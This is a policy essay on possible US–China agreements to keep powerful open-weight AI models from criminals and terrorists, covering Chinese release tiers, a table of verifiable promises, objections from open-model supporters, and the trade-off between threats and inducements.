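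Chinese legal experts suggested a tiered system at a meeting in May. Developers of basic open models would file a notice, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay unpublished or be available only in China. Limiting a model to China would work only if companies kept it on their own servers. If thousands of people in China could download the weights, one of them could put a copy on a foreign website.

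In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for countries to encourage open-source AI and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, which suggests that no strict limit was yet in force, at least for that model.

Limits that China adopted for commercial reasons could still reduce misuse, because a foreign gang can't download a model that was never published. But China might relax those limits as soon as its companies needed more foreign customers. An agreement with the United States would give China another reason to keep the limits.

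### A protocol to keep models from non-state actors

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to Karson and Koh. The talks began in September, and the agreement that followed provided for a dialogue and an incident channel but no such protocol. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to deal with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Quartz, 2026).

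Neither government has published a draft. The protocol could include any of these promises:

| Promise | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unpublished weights from criminals and terrorists | Compare security standards and audit methods | Full proof would reveal the defences |
| Report stolen weights | Ask through the incident channel | A government may not know of a theft or may hide it |
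| Test models before publishing their weights | Repeat the tests on the published model | If the first tests were wrong, it is too late |
| Delay publication of models with strong hacking skills | Note the release date and test the model | Users can train a weaker model further |
| Never publish models that could help a beginner make a biological weapon | Test published models | A state could arrange a "leak" and deny it |

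Promises about releasing models are unusually easy to check. American testers don't need Beijing's permission to examine a model that anyone can download, and they have already assessed GLM-5.2. Inspectors wouldn't have to enter a data centre, which avoids much of the conflict between transparency and security. But testers may discover a violation only after release, when it can't be undone. A useful protocol would therefore require each government to test its own companies' models before release, using a method both had agreed on.

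Hacking and biology need different rules. Software makers can patch many of the flaws that a model might find, so a delay of several months would help if they used the time to fix them. Repairs are slow now, and a delay without more repair work would mostly postpone the attacks. In biology there may be no patch, so a permanent ban makes more sense for models that pass an agreed danger level.

The protocol would bind only two countries, so a company elsewhere could publish a model that neither would allow. The protocol could still help a lot at first, because the leading open-weight models in these tests all come from China.

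### Why defenders of open models object

Supporters of open models have good reasons to resist such a protocol. Users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to their work, and no foreign government can switch it off. Researchers can study its inner workings, and it may also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers too, but they matter more to a small hospital than to a rich intelligence agency.

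Some opponents of controls also fear that controls would concentrate power in a few governments or companies, and argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the claim about defenders, particularly for biological attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. The evidence on hacking is mixed. Project Glasswing helped large companies find many more flaws, but it kept the model from everybody else, so its results can't show what would happen if attackers had the model too.

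These objections are strong against a general ban on open models but weaker against a narrow ban in biology, because most users don't need a model with expert knowledge of virology. A limit based on hacking skill is harder to keep narrow. A model that is very good at programming will usually be good at finding security flaws, so the limit could cover the models that businesses most want. This is another reason to prefer a temporary delay for models with strong hacking skills.

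A limit on open models would also hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. American companies already keep their most capable models closed, whereas Chinese companies use open models to win customers abroad. Beijing may see such a limit as an American attempt to remove a competitor, unless it gets something in return.

### Threats or inducements?

Publishing a model can benefit one country even if it harms the world as a whole. Suppose that publication is worth 10 units to China, and that misuse of the model will do 30 units of damage, spread evenly over ten countries including China. China gains 7 units on net, while the world as a whole loses 20. If the United States threatens a penalty of 20 units and China sees a 20% chance that it will be imposed, China still expects to gain 3 units by publishing. If the United States also offers help worth 4 units for as long as the weights stay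 unpublished, China does slightly better by not publishing.

Sabotage would be a poor threat here because it can't undo a publication, and few would believe that Washington would risk a war over a programming model. Economic threats are more believable. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned American chips, and Quartz reports that the US is considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Moonshot made its cuts while under this pressure, but it may have had other reasons. Pressure can also backfire. After the United States restricted Mythos, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360 said China needed a Mythos of its own.

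Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as a successful inducement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear and chemical weapons there so that terrorists wouldn't get them. But China has plenty of money, and its models are valuable products rather than leftover weapons. It would probably care more about security help or access to better models than about payment.

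Help with security is easier to offer, because American and Chinese companies could exchange methods for catching disloyal employees or checking who rents their computers without revealing how they protect a particular model. Each country would benefit if the other's models were harder for criminals to steal.

Access to a better model would be worth more, because Chinese firms could use it to find flaws in their own software, as Project Glasswing's members did. But the offer would quickly lose its value as Chinese models caught up. Mythos Preview was far ahead of them in the spring, and by November Chinese companies could download a model that matched Mythos Preview's successor on AISI's networks. Only the newest American model would be a strong inducement, and Washington least wants Chinese engineers to use that one.

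American companies could instead keep the model private and use it to search for flaws in open-source software that Chinese hospitals and power companies use, then report the flaws to its maintainers. Americans often run the same software, so they would benefit from the repairs too. China might doubt that it was hearing about every flaw, and Washington would have to accept that it was also protecting a rival's networks. But Washington could stop the searches if China broke its promise, whereas nobody can take back a model after publishing it.
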